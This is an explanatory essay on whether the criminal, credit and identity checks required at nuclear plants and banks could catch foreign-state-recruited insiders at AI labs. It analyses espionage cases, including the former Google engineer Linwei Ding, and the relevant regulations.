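# Can criminal and financial background checks catch state-recruited insiders at AI labs?

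## What is the argument, and how do states get people inside companies?

Record-based screening means checking records of a person's identity, criminal convictions, credit history, education and past jobs. Nuclear plants and banks must do this for the people they trust with sensitive access, and people worried about security at AI labs (companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop the most capable AI models) often cite these industries as an example to follow. The usual objection is that a foreign state can recruit, or send, someone whose records are clean.

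In security, an insider is anyone with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or information, so nearly all insiders are ordinary staff and contractors. A state-recruited insider knowingly works for a foreign government, whether recruited before or after being hired. Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping spying by foreign states. Governments do most of it, though companies increasingly do some of their own.

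Concern about state-recruited insiders at AI labs rose sharply in 2026. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, spoke at a House Intelligence Committee hearing in July. He said that for China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its civilian spy agency, the place to look today was "frontier model companies". The labs seem to agree. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November, up from 14 in all of 2025, and OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. By then police had arrested an OpenAI engineer over a listening device in a conference room, and Jensen Huang had lost his post as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials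 believe the MSS had recruited. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets got out. The woman was an executive at a different firm, so no check on Nvidia's staff would have covered her.

### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the objection to relying on records runs like this:

1. An employer who checks records finds people who have left a trace of misconduct or financial distress, or who have made a false claim about themselves.
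2. A foreign state that wants an insider can choose someone who has left no such trace, or can approach a member of staff after the employer has finished checking.
3. State-recruited insiders therefore pass the checks about as easily as their honest colleagues.
4. At an AI lab, state-recruited insiders are the people who could do the most harm.
5. So the checks miss the people who matter most.

The first step concerns what the checks cover, which anyone can settle by reading the rules. The second concerns whom states recruit. A state can pick a person with a clean record, but whether states regularly do so is an empirical question, because recruiters' choices are limited. They need someone who has the right access and is also willing, and what makes a person willing, such as debt, may show up in a credit file.

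Step three is the easiest to test. One can check what was in the files of people later exposed as spies on the day they started work. The test is flawed because it includes only spies who got caught, and the more careful ones may have had even less in their files. Step four mixes fact with a judgement about which harms are worst.

If steps three and four hold, the conclusion follows, but it doesn't mean that background checks are useless. They can still keep out embezzlers and people with invented degrees. They also shrink the pool of people a state can use, because it must find a willing engineer who also has a clean record.

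### What an AI lab has to lose

Step four depends on the value of what a lab holds, starting with model weights. These are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable computers without having paid to train it. Labs also hold source code, research methods, designs for chips and data centres, and plans for future models. The research methods include knowledge of what failed, which a researcher can carry out in their head. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds unreleased models and the procedures for evaluating them. For example, a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons might expose whoever runs it to dangerous information.

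According to Defense One, stolen research lets a rival close a technological gap without the cost or delay of doing the work. Feith's testimony to the same committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, listed the returns on hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment among the things at risk. He also described distillation, which needs no insider because a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. The White House said in April 2026 that foreign entities, mostly in China, were distilling US models through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. Insiders are therefore most useful for obtaining what a model's outputs do not reveal, such as its weights or the code that produced them. Only a few employees can move raw weights, so Just Security recommends that labs scrutinise those employees most closely.

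### How a state gains an insider

A state's most direct route into a company is to have someone apply for a job. Glenn Duffie Shriver, an American who had studied in China, met three people in Shanghai in 2004 who turned out to be Chinese intelligence officers. At their request he applied to the State Department and then the CIA, and between 2005 and 2010 he took more than $70,000 from them in three cash payments, according to the Justice Department's *Michigan Man Pleads Guilty to Attempting to Spy*. A court sentenced him to 48 months in prison. Washingtonian magazine wrote that seemingly nothing in his background marked him as a likely mole, and his ordinariness may have been part of his appeal to the officers.

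No published account of the case points to a conviction or a bad debt that a check could have found. Shriver met the officers about 20 times and traveled to China in 2007 to collect $40,000 for having applied to the CIA. The meetings left nothing that an employer could order from a records agency. The trip would have left traces in a passport and in border files, which governments hold. Shriver concealed both the meetings and the trip from the CIA and lied again in his screening interviews, but he did not get the job. The Washington Times (2010) reported that US officials credited the agency's security and counterintelligence screening, though the CIA would not explain how it had caught him. His case supports the objection for criminal and credit records, but it also shows that a deeper screen run by an intelligence agency can catch someone whose records are clean.

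An MSS officer named Xu Yanjun formally registered Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, as an overseas agent in January 2014. In May 2016 Ji joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with scarce skills, hoping to get quick citizenship and then a top-secret security clearance (government permission to see classified information). When he enlisted, there was a record of his work as an agent, but it was in the MSS's files. The Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison* gives the history of both men.

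The case of Alexey Karetnikov, from the technology industry, is less clear. He spent nine months as a software tester at Microsoft before the United States deported him in 2010. CBS News' *Russian Spy #12 Worked at Microsoft* called him a spy, but he was deported for immigration violations, and it is unclear what his mission was, if he had one. A Facebook page in his name listed an earlier job at NeoBIT, a technology company with links to Russian defence and intelligence agencies. Record-based screening does cover past employment, but this clue was useful only to someone who knew what NeoBIT was.

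A state can instead recruit someone who already has the job, as Xu also did. In March 2017 an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati was invited to give a talk at a university in China. According to the Colorado television station KOAA, Chinese intelligence had found him on LinkedIn, and he did not know that the free trip and the $3,500 fee were part of an attempt to recruit him. After the visit the FBI took over his side of the correspondence. Xu asked for design information and then for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. In April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium with cash to meet the engineer, and the authorities arrested Xu there. A background check when GE hired the engineer could not have found any of this, because the recruitment attempt began after he was hired.

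Recruiters of this kind offer money, career openings or a cause, and they seldom begin by asking for secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma, said that an approach may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app. German prosecutors allege that a married couple cultivated professors of AI and other subjects and drew some of them to China for paid lectures, which turned out to be for state arms companies. *Nvidia Scandal Raises New Concerns About Scale of Chinese Spying* (Martin and Heijmans, 2026), which covers the German case, also contains the best counterexample to the objection. Taiwan says that Chinese operatives search social media for soldiers in debt, offer them loans and then press them for secrets. A credit check might well identify those soldiers, particularly if the employer repeated it after hiring. It would help less where little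 money changes hands. In a Justice Department announcement of the four-year sentence given to Michael Schena, a State Department employee who passed defence information to China, a prosecutor said he had received a "paltry amount" for it.

Career offers are harder to classify. China runs talent programmes, such as Qiming, that invite leading researchers to move there, and Just Security notes that these have also courted people with no ties to the country. Taking a better job is not spying, but the opening statement at a June 2026 hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) listed talent recruitment, alongside espionage and blackmail, among the Chinese Communist Party's methods of undermining the United States. A criminal or credit file would not show an employee's undisclosed tie to such a programme.

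A state can pressure an employee without offering anything. An official visits the employee's parents or siblings abroad, and the employee learns that their safety or livelihood depends on cooperation. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing before selling shares to the public, warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join. It is hard to say how often states use relatives this way, because people under such pressure have strong reasons to keep quiet. The employee already has these relatives when hired, but having family abroad is not a crime and doesn't appear on a credit report. An employer learns of it by asking, in what security staff would call a foreign-influence check, which reviews a person's foreign contacts, travel, money and obligations for signs that a state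 could direct or pressure them. At an AI lab, asking would not narrow the list of people much, because roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate that Just Security cites.

Some insiders recruit themselves. In June 2006 Elliot Doxer, who worked in the finance department of the internet company Akamai, emailed the Israeli consulate in Boston and offered any information that might help Israel. He spoke of loyalty to "our homeland" and also asked for pay. A US federal agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer eventually replied, and over the next 18 months Doxer went to their hiding place for messages at least 62 times. According to the Justice Department's *Brookline Man Pleads Guilty to Foreign Economic Espionage* (2011), he handed over customer lists, contracts and a directory of Akamai's employees, and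 described the company's security systems. A finance clerk at an AI lab could supply much the same information, and a staff directory would help anyone planning to approach other employees. Doxer already had the job when he made his offer, and even a thorough hiring check cannot detect a decision that the person has not yet made.

The last route is a worker under a false identity, a tactic familiar from North Korean remote workers. Anthropic said in its filing that it had already been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". In these cases something is already wrong on the hiring date, and identity records ought to show it, but they may not. An interviewee in TechRadar described a fake applicant whose driving licence photograph showed oddly pixelated ears, and whose interview answers were suspiciously fluent because an AI system was feeding them to him. The standard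 checks missed both signs because they confirm only that documents agree with one another and that a record exists. They do not establish that the person on the screen is the one in the record, so an impostor who uses a real person's name also gets that person's clean history.

### Agents, entrepreneurs and thieves

Public debate tends to use the word "spy" for people who have little in common. Ji was an agent in the strict sense because he had a handler and carried out tasks for an intelligence service. Other employees steal for a venture of their own that a foreign state would welcome. Feith's example is the former Google engineer who took AI secrets while secretly building a business in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Many people who take a company's files have no state in mind and want a better job at a competitor or a head start for their own firm.

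US law makes a different distinction, between trade secret theft and economic espionage. Trade secret theft is taking valuable secret business information. It becomes economic espionage when the thief intends the theft to benefit a foreign government or its agents, or knows that it will. The Justice Department's *Former GE Power Engineer Sentenced for Conspiracy to Commit Economic Espionage* uses the phrase "knowing or intending to benefit" China. The thief doesn't need to have had orders from a spy agency. Doxer pleaded guilty to economic espionage although the only "intelligence officer" he dealt with worked for the US government, and prosecutors stressed that they weren't accusing Israel of any wrongdoing. A conviction for economic espionage is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a state recruited the thief.

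In China's case, the difference between an agent and an entrepreneur can also be small in practice. INSA, an association of US intelligence and security professionals, describes a "whole of society" approach in which universities, banks and commercial companies gather technology alongside government agencies. An engineer's business partner may have official backing that the engineer only partly understands.

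The distinction matters for step two of the argument, which depends on someone choosing the insider. An intelligence service may pick an agent partly because the agent's records are clean. Nobody picks the entrepreneur, whose records are probably clean because most engineers' records are. Both would pass the same check, but the agent is easier to find by other means because counterintelligence can watch the officer handling them. Xu, for example, handled Ji and also ran the approach to the GE engineer, so a single officer linked the two cases. An entrepreneur working alone has no such officer, and neither does an ordinary thief, though a thief who has stolen from an employer before may have a record of it.

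## What do nuclear and banking background checks examine?

The argument's first step is that a check finds only people with some trace of past trouble. This fairly describes the rules for banks but is too narrow for nuclear plants. Plant operators collect much the same records, but they also have psychologists assess applicants, and they train everyone with access to report colleagues who behave oddly. Neither industry's published rules include a question about foreign contacts.

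### An applicant at a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, requires vetting for "unescorted access", meaning permission to enter the protected part of a plant without a minder. The main rule is section 73.56 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published online as eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. It also covers anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security electronically, even from off site, so a remote network administrator goes through the same process as a pipefitter. The company that runs the plant does the vetting or hires a contractor, and the NRC inspects the programme.

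The company must have "high assurance" that these people are trustworthy and reliable and pose no unreasonable risk to public safety or to "the common defense and security". The only danger the rule names is radiological sabotage, deliberate damage that could expose the public to radiation.

Applicants first sign a consent form and fill in a personal history questionnaire. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Nuclear Power Plant Access Authorization Program* (2014), an industry guide, lists the questionnaire's minimum contents, including date and place of birth, immigration status, addresses, references, jobs, credit and criminal history. The company can deny access to anyone who lies on the form or refuses to complete it.

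**Identity.** The company must confirm that the Social Security number belongs to the applicant and, for a foreign national, that the claimed immigration status is correct. It also compares the claimed identity with the fingerprint results if it has them. The NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), a draft guide, recommends examining a government photo ID and comparing it with independent sources. For foreign nationals, the company can query SAVE, a federal immigration database, while contractors can use E-Verify, the federal system for confirming work eligibility.

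The identity check is the step most likely to expose an impostor, especially because plant workers must give fingerprints in person. But fingerprints reveal a false name only if the FBI already has them on file under a different one. The NRC's *Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations of 10 CFR 73.56 Requirements* (2026) is the fifth revision of a memo that excuses certain breaches of the identity rule, which suggests that plants have had trouble with this check.

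**Employment.** This check covers the three years before the application, or the time since the applicant turned 18 if that is shorter. For the latest year, the company must contact every employer. For the two years before that, it need only contact the employer for whom the applicant claims to have worked longest in each calendar month. The company also finds out what applicants did while unemployed, and confirms that those who say they were students were enrolled and received grades.

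The industry guide tells investigators to ask former employers about dates, disciplinary history and reasons for leaving, followed by nine more questions, nearly all about drugs and alcohol. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Oversight of the Access Authorization Program* (2010), many former employers confirmed only the dates because they feared being sued, and the company could then accept a co-worker's word or a pay stub instead. The check can expose an invented job or a dismissal for theft. It would cover a job like the one on Karetnikov's Facebook page only if that job fell within the previous three years.

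**Credit.** The company evaluates the applicant's full credit history and looks for misuse of Social Security numbers. If an applicant has lived abroad and has less than seven years of credit history in the United States, the company must document its attempts to get information from the other country, but those attempts don't have to succeed. Many researchers at AI labs grew up or studied abroad, so a lab following this rule might often have only a record of its attempts.

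A credit report lists debts and missed payments, but not income or bank balances. It may therefore show why a foreign service's money would tempt someone, but not that they have taken it. The cash paid to Shriver would not have appeared on one.

**References.** An interviewer speaks to people who know the applicant, other than close relatives and household members. The interviews must focus on the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability. A referee might mention that the applicant has a friend at a consulate, but the rule does not require the interviewer to ask about such contacts.

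**Criminal history.** Section 73.57, online as eCFR's *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access*, governs the fingerprint check. The company sends the prints to the NRC, which passes them to the FBI and forwards whatever comes back. There is no look-back limit, and the company must evaluate the entire record. It may not refuse access solely because of an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal, or because of one more than a year old whose outcome is unknown. It also may not use the results to discriminate by national origin. (Other laws limit how employers in general may use criminal and credit records.)

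The FBI's fingerprint check returns a person's history of arrests and their outcomes. The bureau keeps its suspicions about people elsewhere, so an applicant's check could come back clean even while FBI counterintelligence agents were investigating them as a possible spy.

Applicants take a standardised psychological test, and a licensed psychologist or psychiatrist sets the thresholds in advance. Applicants whose scores suggest a problem then have a clinical interview. Those applying for critical jobs, such as reactor operator, armed guard or network administrator, are interviewed whatever their scores. The assessment looks for personality disturbances or mental illness that might affect trustworthiness. It could plausibly detect traits that a recruiter would exploit, but a well-adjusted person who has agreed to work for a foreign government has no symptoms to detect.

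Applicants also take a drug test. A "reviewing official" at the company then weighs all the results and decides whether to grant access; the NRC does not vet applicants itself. The official may refuse someone early but may not grant access until every element is complete. Rejected applicants can ask for an impartial internal review. One strength of the nuclear system is that companies share their decisions through an industry database, so a rejected applicant cannot quietly try another plant. Someone whom one plant has turned down cannot enter another, even under escort, without going through the full initial process again.

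### Watching people who already have access

The nuclear model includes safeguards against approaches that come after hiring, like the one to the GE engineer. Everyone with unescorted access takes training in behavioural observation, passes an exam and has a refresher about every 12 months. They must report any behaviour in others that might threaten safety or security, and the reviewing official must then reassess that person. Workers must also promptly report their own arrests and criminal charges. Supervisors review each person once a year.

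Observation by co-workers depends on what they have learned to notice and whether they report it. Sharif Mobley worked as a labourer at six US nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008, and was arrested in Yemen in 2010 as a suspected member of al Qaeda. According to the Inspector General's audit, which members of Congress requested after the arrest, he had told co-workers that they were brothers in the union but should look out if a holy war came. He had also been seen with a picture of a mushroom cloud on his personal computer. An employee who had known him since 2002 was aware of this, but the industry learned of it only when it investigated after his arrest. NRC inspectors told the auditors that the observation programme was essentially about recognising colleagues who abused drugs or alcohol.

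Mobley did not have access to computer systems or protected security information at the plants, and NRC managers saw no evidence that he had become radicalised before his last job there. The training may have improved since then, but the audit's recommendation on it is blacked out in the public version. Still, his remarks were much more obvious warning signs than a careful spy would give. If co-workers did not report those remarks, they would be less likely to report a colleague who had taken a paid trip to give a lecture.

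The company must also update the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, or every three for people in critical jobs. People in those jobs have a new psychological assessment every five years as well. Managers must reapprove the list of people allowed into the most sensitive areas at least every 31 days, but this only tests whether those people still need access. The sting against Doxer and the approach to the GE engineer each lasted less than two years, so either could have started and finished between two rounds of checks.

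The NRC now wants to reduce these requirements. In June 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed dropping credit rechecks, saying that experience had shown they "add little value" and that criminal updates and observation were better at finding problems. Supervisors who see a worker often enough to form a sound opinion would no longer have to do the annual review. Under the draft guide, companies could also wait up to ten years between criminal checks if they join a service such as the FBI's Rap Back, which sends an alert when an enrolled person has a new criminal record entry. Rap Back is a narrow form of continuous vetting, the automatic and repeated checking of records after a person is approved. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gave 12 January 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

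The NRC made the proposal in response to an executive order to reduce the burden on the industry, so it had a reason to look for savings. It was also judging general reliability, not resistance to foreign recruiters. Even so, its view of credit rechecks is a reason to doubt that repeated checks would catch many people whom a foreign service had approached over their debts, a hope raised by the case of the indebted soldiers in Taiwan.

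"Nuclear-style vetting" also varies between plants. eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants* allows some newer plants to use a lighter programme if the operator can show that an attacker could not achieve a damaging result. The NRC's proposal describes this programme as having no psychological assessment and much less training in observation. Anyone who recommends the nuclear model to AI labs should therefore specify which version they mean.

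### Watch lists and foreign contacts

Neither 73.56 nor 73.57 mentions a watch list or an intelligence file, but nuclear workers' names do reach an organisation that keeps a watch list. In 2006 the NRC signed an agreement with the FBI-run Terrorist Screening Center to support terrorist screening. In its June 2026 proposal, the NRC refers to continued reporting of access information to the centre, now called the Threat Screening Center, and gives that reporting as a reason why looser identity rules would be safe.

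This goes beyond what a company could do with a commercial background check. But the agreement was for finding terrorists, and checking people against any list finds only those the government has already put on it. Someone like Shriver would have had to come to the government's attention first.

The published nuclear rules contain no step that examines an applicant's foreign contacts. They treat foreign nationals differently only in validating immigration status and searching for overseas credit records. The NRC's *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026) is guidance on validating immigration status, despite its broad title. In 2010 the Inspector General's auditors noted that the questionnaires did not require applicants to disclose foreign travel. An interviewee had suggested adding it, and the discussion that follows is redacted. Four years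 later, the industry guide's list of minimum contents still did not include travel, foreign contacts or relatives abroad.

That evidence is incomplete. The list is a minimum, and the rule lets companies demand any personal history the reviewing official needs, so some may also ask about foreign ties. The NRC also endorses an earlier revision of the industry guide but withholds that revision from the public because it contains security-related information. A restricted supplement covers further identity checks. Under the public texts, though, a company can still approve someone without learning whether a foreign official pays them or has visited their parents.

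The omission makes sense given the attacker the NRC had in mind. After the September 11 attacks, the NRC put more emphasis on the trustworthiness of people with unescorted access. Its 2026 proposal says the "design basis threat", the standard attack that plants must be able to withstand, focuses on non-state actors. The rules are therefore meant mainly to keep out a terrorist or an unstable employee who might damage a reactor. A spy at an AI lab wants to steal files without disrupting the lab's work.

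Screening is also only one of a plant's defences. According to the industry guide, once an insider has access, preventing harm depends on detecting them or denying them the opportunity through physical and computer security. Guards and barriers can stop a saboteur whom the psychologist missed. The equivalent for an AI lab would be limits on who can copy model weights, which work even against an insider with a clean record.

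### Banks and brokers

The financial rules have a narrower aim: to keep people with a history of dishonesty away from other people's money. The main one for banks is Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. According to the ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC finalizes rule easing bank hiring restrictions* (2024), it generally prohibits banks from hiring anyone convicted of an offence involving dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering without first seeking consent from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. The FDIC explains that anyone covered by the ban also may not directly or indirectly own or control an insured bank, or take part in its affairs.

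Shapiro and Norwillo (2024) explain in *FDIC Approves Final Rule to Update Its Section 19 Regulations* that a bank must make a "reasonable, documented inquiry" to verify that it is not hiring someone with a covered offence. The fine for a knowing violation can reach $1 million a day, which gives banks a strong reason to run criminal checks on everyone. But the rule targets known offenders. Section 19 does not itself require a credit report or a psychological test, though many banks go further voluntarily.

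Congress loosened the ban through the Fair Hiring in Banking Act, in force since December 2022, which exempts certain older offences, some that people committed at 21 or younger, and relatively minor ones. The FDIC's *Fair Hiring in Banking Act* (2024) updated the regulations to match. The change is sensible if the worry is fraud, because a shoplifting conviction from a person's youth is weak evidence that they will embezzle decades later. It hardly matters for state-recruited insiders, because most of them have no conviction to exempt.

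In the securities industry, Rule 17f-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires brokers, dealers and certain other firms to fingerprint their partners, directors, officers and employees and submit the prints for an FBI check. It exempts staff who do not sell securities, handle securities, money or the original records of either, or supervise people who do. A software engineer might well be exempt. The fingerprints help firms find people under "statutory disqualification", a legal bar on working in the industry without regulators' permission. Its triggers include any felony conviction in the past ten years, certain lesser financial crimes and some orders from regulators.

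The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a broker-funded body that regulates brokers under SEC oversight, requires a broader inquiry. Under its Rule 3110(e), a firm must investigate the character, business reputation, qualifications and experience of anyone it wants to register. It must also verify the person's registration form, Form U4, within 30 days of filing, at least by searching reasonably available public records. The form covers ten years of employment and five years of addresses, as well as criminal charges, customer complaints, bankruptcies and unpaid court judgments. A firm may order a credit report as part of this work, but the rule requires only the public records search.

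Form U4 does ask about convictions in foreign courts and penalties from foreign financial regulators. These questions extend the search for dishonesty to other countries, but they would not reveal that an applicant had a friend in a foreign intelligence service. Firms must also supervise registered staff after hiring them, partly by reviewing their correspondence. This supervision is the closest thing in finance to behavioural observation. Its purpose is to protect customers and markets, but it might catch someone who sent files out by work email.

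The bank's ban would probably cover a person convicted of stealing trade secrets, because the crime involves dishonesty. A recent felony conviction would also disqualify that person from a brokerage. Neither set of rules would have stopped Doxer from joining Akamai's finance department, unless he had a conviction that no account of his case mentions.

### The checks against the routes of recruitment

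The table compares each check with the ways states gain insiders. The entries are judgements based on the text of the rules, not measured success rates. "Brokers" means securities firms under the SEC and FINRA rules.

| Check | Required for | Agent sent to apply | Employee who is recruited, or volunteers, after hiring | Employee pressured through relatives abroad | Applicant under a false identity |
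|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nuclear plants | No help if the agent uses a real name | None | None | Best chance of detection |
| Past jobs and education | Nuclear plants, brokers | Only if the history is false or the reviewer recognises a suspicious employer | None | None | Good if the history is invented, poor if it belongs to a real person |
| Credit | Nuclear plants | May show debt, but not secret payments | May show new debt, if the employer repeats the check | None | May expose a misused Social Security number |
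| Character references | Nuclear plants | Only if a referee volunteers something | None | Only if a referee mentions the relatives | Some, if the referees know the real person |
| Criminal record | Nuclear plants, banks, brokers | Only with an earlier arrest or conviction | Only after an arrest | None | Good if the FBI holds the person's fingerprints |
| Terrorist watch list | Nuclear plants, through the NRC | Only if the government has already listed the agent | Only if the government lists the employee later | None | Poor, unless the false name is listed |
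| Psychological assessment | Most nuclear plants | Slight | Slight, and repeated only for critical jobs | Slight | Slight |
| Observation by colleagues or supervisors | Nuclear plants; brokers in another form | Some, once the agent starts work | Some, if the employee's behaviour changes and a colleague reports it | Some, if the strain shows | Some, if colleagues meet the person |
| Questions about foreign contacts and travel | Neither industry's published rules | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

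## Would those checks have stopped the Google engineer convicted in 2026?

Criminal and financial background checks would almost certainly not have stopped Linwei Ding because, as far as anyone has shown, there was nothing for them to find when Google hired him. He started work in May 2019, and his earliest known contact with a recruiter in China came in August 2020. He began copying confidential files in May 2022.

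After a jury convicted Ding in January 2026, an FBI assistant director said he had stolen Google's secrets "on behalf of China's government", according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. That description became harder to defend in August, when the trial judge threw out every count that depended on a benefit to the Chinese government.

### Two jobs at once

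Ding, a Chinese national, finished college in Dalian in 2010 and moved to California, where he earned a master's degree. The Wire China reported that he then worked at two leading US chip-design firms, Marvell Semiconductor and Cadence Design Systems, and bought a townhouse near San Francisco in 2018. At Google he wrote software for the data centres that train AI models. The job gave him authorised access to confidential material about the hardware, the software and the models that ran on them, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

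A year into the job, Ding was looking for another one. He talked over WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, to a recruiter named Julian Li, who introduced him to six companies in China during 2021 and early 2022. Little came of these introductions. Meituan, best known for food delivery, thought he didn't have enough experience developing GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI. In April 2022 Li put him in touch with Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, and they spoke in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from Google's network to a personal account. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800). Ding accepted but kept his job at Google.

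The uploads continued until the spring of 2023. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages, and said 105 of the documents contained trade secrets. The secrets covered the design of Google's own AI chips, the machines built around them and around GPUs, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The indictment's seven categories of secrets did not include model weights.

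Ding spent nearly five months in China from late October 2022 and joined Rongshu's meetings with venture capital firms there, all of which declined to invest. He left Rongshu in April 2023 and became chief executive of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for running large groups of AI chips. That autumn he joined MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups, and on 24 November he pitched Zhisuan on stage in Beijing. A company document from the same week referred to Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

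### What is left of the verdict

A grand jury in San Francisco indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025, a superseding indictment replaced those charges with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that a jury found him guilty on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026.

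Ding's lawyers did not deny that he copied documents or started a company. They said he took notes to remember his own work, and that plenty of people in Silicon Valley plan a start-up while employed by a big company. One of them told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime. They also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, and an expert witness for the defence thought it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild Google's system from them. In closing, his lawyer Grant Fondo said that Ding never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

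The defence had considerable support on that last point. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the files to anyone, or even that he opened them after uploading them. They said the product video in his MiraclePlus application showed him explaining technology that Google had built. If so, some of Google's know-how reached outsiders even if the files did not. In April 2025 the judge, Vince Chhabria, said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

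Chhabria nevertheless let the theft convictions stand. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files.

The economic espionage counts failed because the prosecutors' evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind, though real, dated from after the uploads ended. In November 2023 he told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would put 10 million yuan into Zhisuan if MiraclePlus took part. He met officials from a government industrial zone in Chongqing, and his pitch listed a state-owned supercomputer maker as a prospective customer. Around early December, more than six months after the uploads ended, he applied to a talent programme run by a Shanghai district, saying he would help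 China build world-class computing infrastructure.

Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies* reported that at a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer what Ding had intended in the spring from whom he met in November. Prosecutors replied that Ding could have planned to work with state bodies from the start, and that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was plainly courting state customers. Chhabria answered that Ding had already stolen the files by then. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* reported that he added at a second hearing that prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft.

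The judge acquitted Ding of all seven economic espionage counts on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reported that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The maximum sentence was ten years on each theft count.

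The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious".

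### Ding's file in 2019

Ding probably had a clean record before this case, and the rest of this comparison assumes so, but the question is not settled. Neither the Department of Justice's indictment nor The Wire China's account mentions an earlier conviction, a bad debt or trouble with a previous employer. This is weak evidence, since an indictment sets out the alleged crime and not the defendant's past. Chhabria also let him stay free between verdict and sentence after finding that he was neither a danger to the public nor likely to flee, and his sentence of under a year would be surprising for someone with a long criminal history.

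If Google had put the engineer through the nuclear screening process in spring 2019, the identity check would have confirmed his real name and immigration status. A year later, he was in the final stages of getting a green card. The employment check covers three years, which he had probably spent at well-known American chip companies. The brokers' form would have gone back to around his student days, but it would not have revealed anything that has since come to light.

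His credit file may have looked better than average. He had lived in the United States for about nine years, long enough to have the seven years of history that nuclear operators look for, and he had bought a home the year before. If he took out a mortgage, a lender had recently examined his finances and approved the loan.

Nobody has published what Ding's referees would have said in 2019, but a later episode shows how easily a candidate can get round a reference check. MiraclePlus asked him for two professional references. He named a Google vice-president he had never met and, prosecutors said, set up an email account in that man's name. Someone using the account agreed to speak to MiraclePlus by phone but not by video. The next day, a day before the scheduled call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place, but MiraclePlus accepted him. A nuclear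 investigator who found referees independently would be harder to fool.

The psychological assessment is the hardest element to judge. In hindsight, the invented referee suggests that Ding was unusually comfortable with deceit, and a good clinician might have noticed signs of that. But no one has suggested that he had the kind of disorder that plant psychologists look for. At trial, he came across as an engineer who wanted a bigger career than the one he had, an ambition that many of Google's staff probably share.

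The banking rules would not have stopped him either, because he had no conviction at the time. He has since been convicted, so a criminal check would alert his next employer to what he did at Google.

Even if Google had added a question about foreign ties, he could have answered it truthfully in 2019. He was a Chinese citizen with a degree from a Chinese university, and he presumably had relatives in China. Many honest engineers would have given the same answer.

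### Rechecks in 2022 and 2023

On the nuclear industry's normal five-year cycle, Ding's first recheck would have been due in May 2024, four months after he resigned. On the three-year cycle for critical jobs, it would have been due in mid-May 2022, about a week before his first upload. The next would have been in May 2025, after both indictments.

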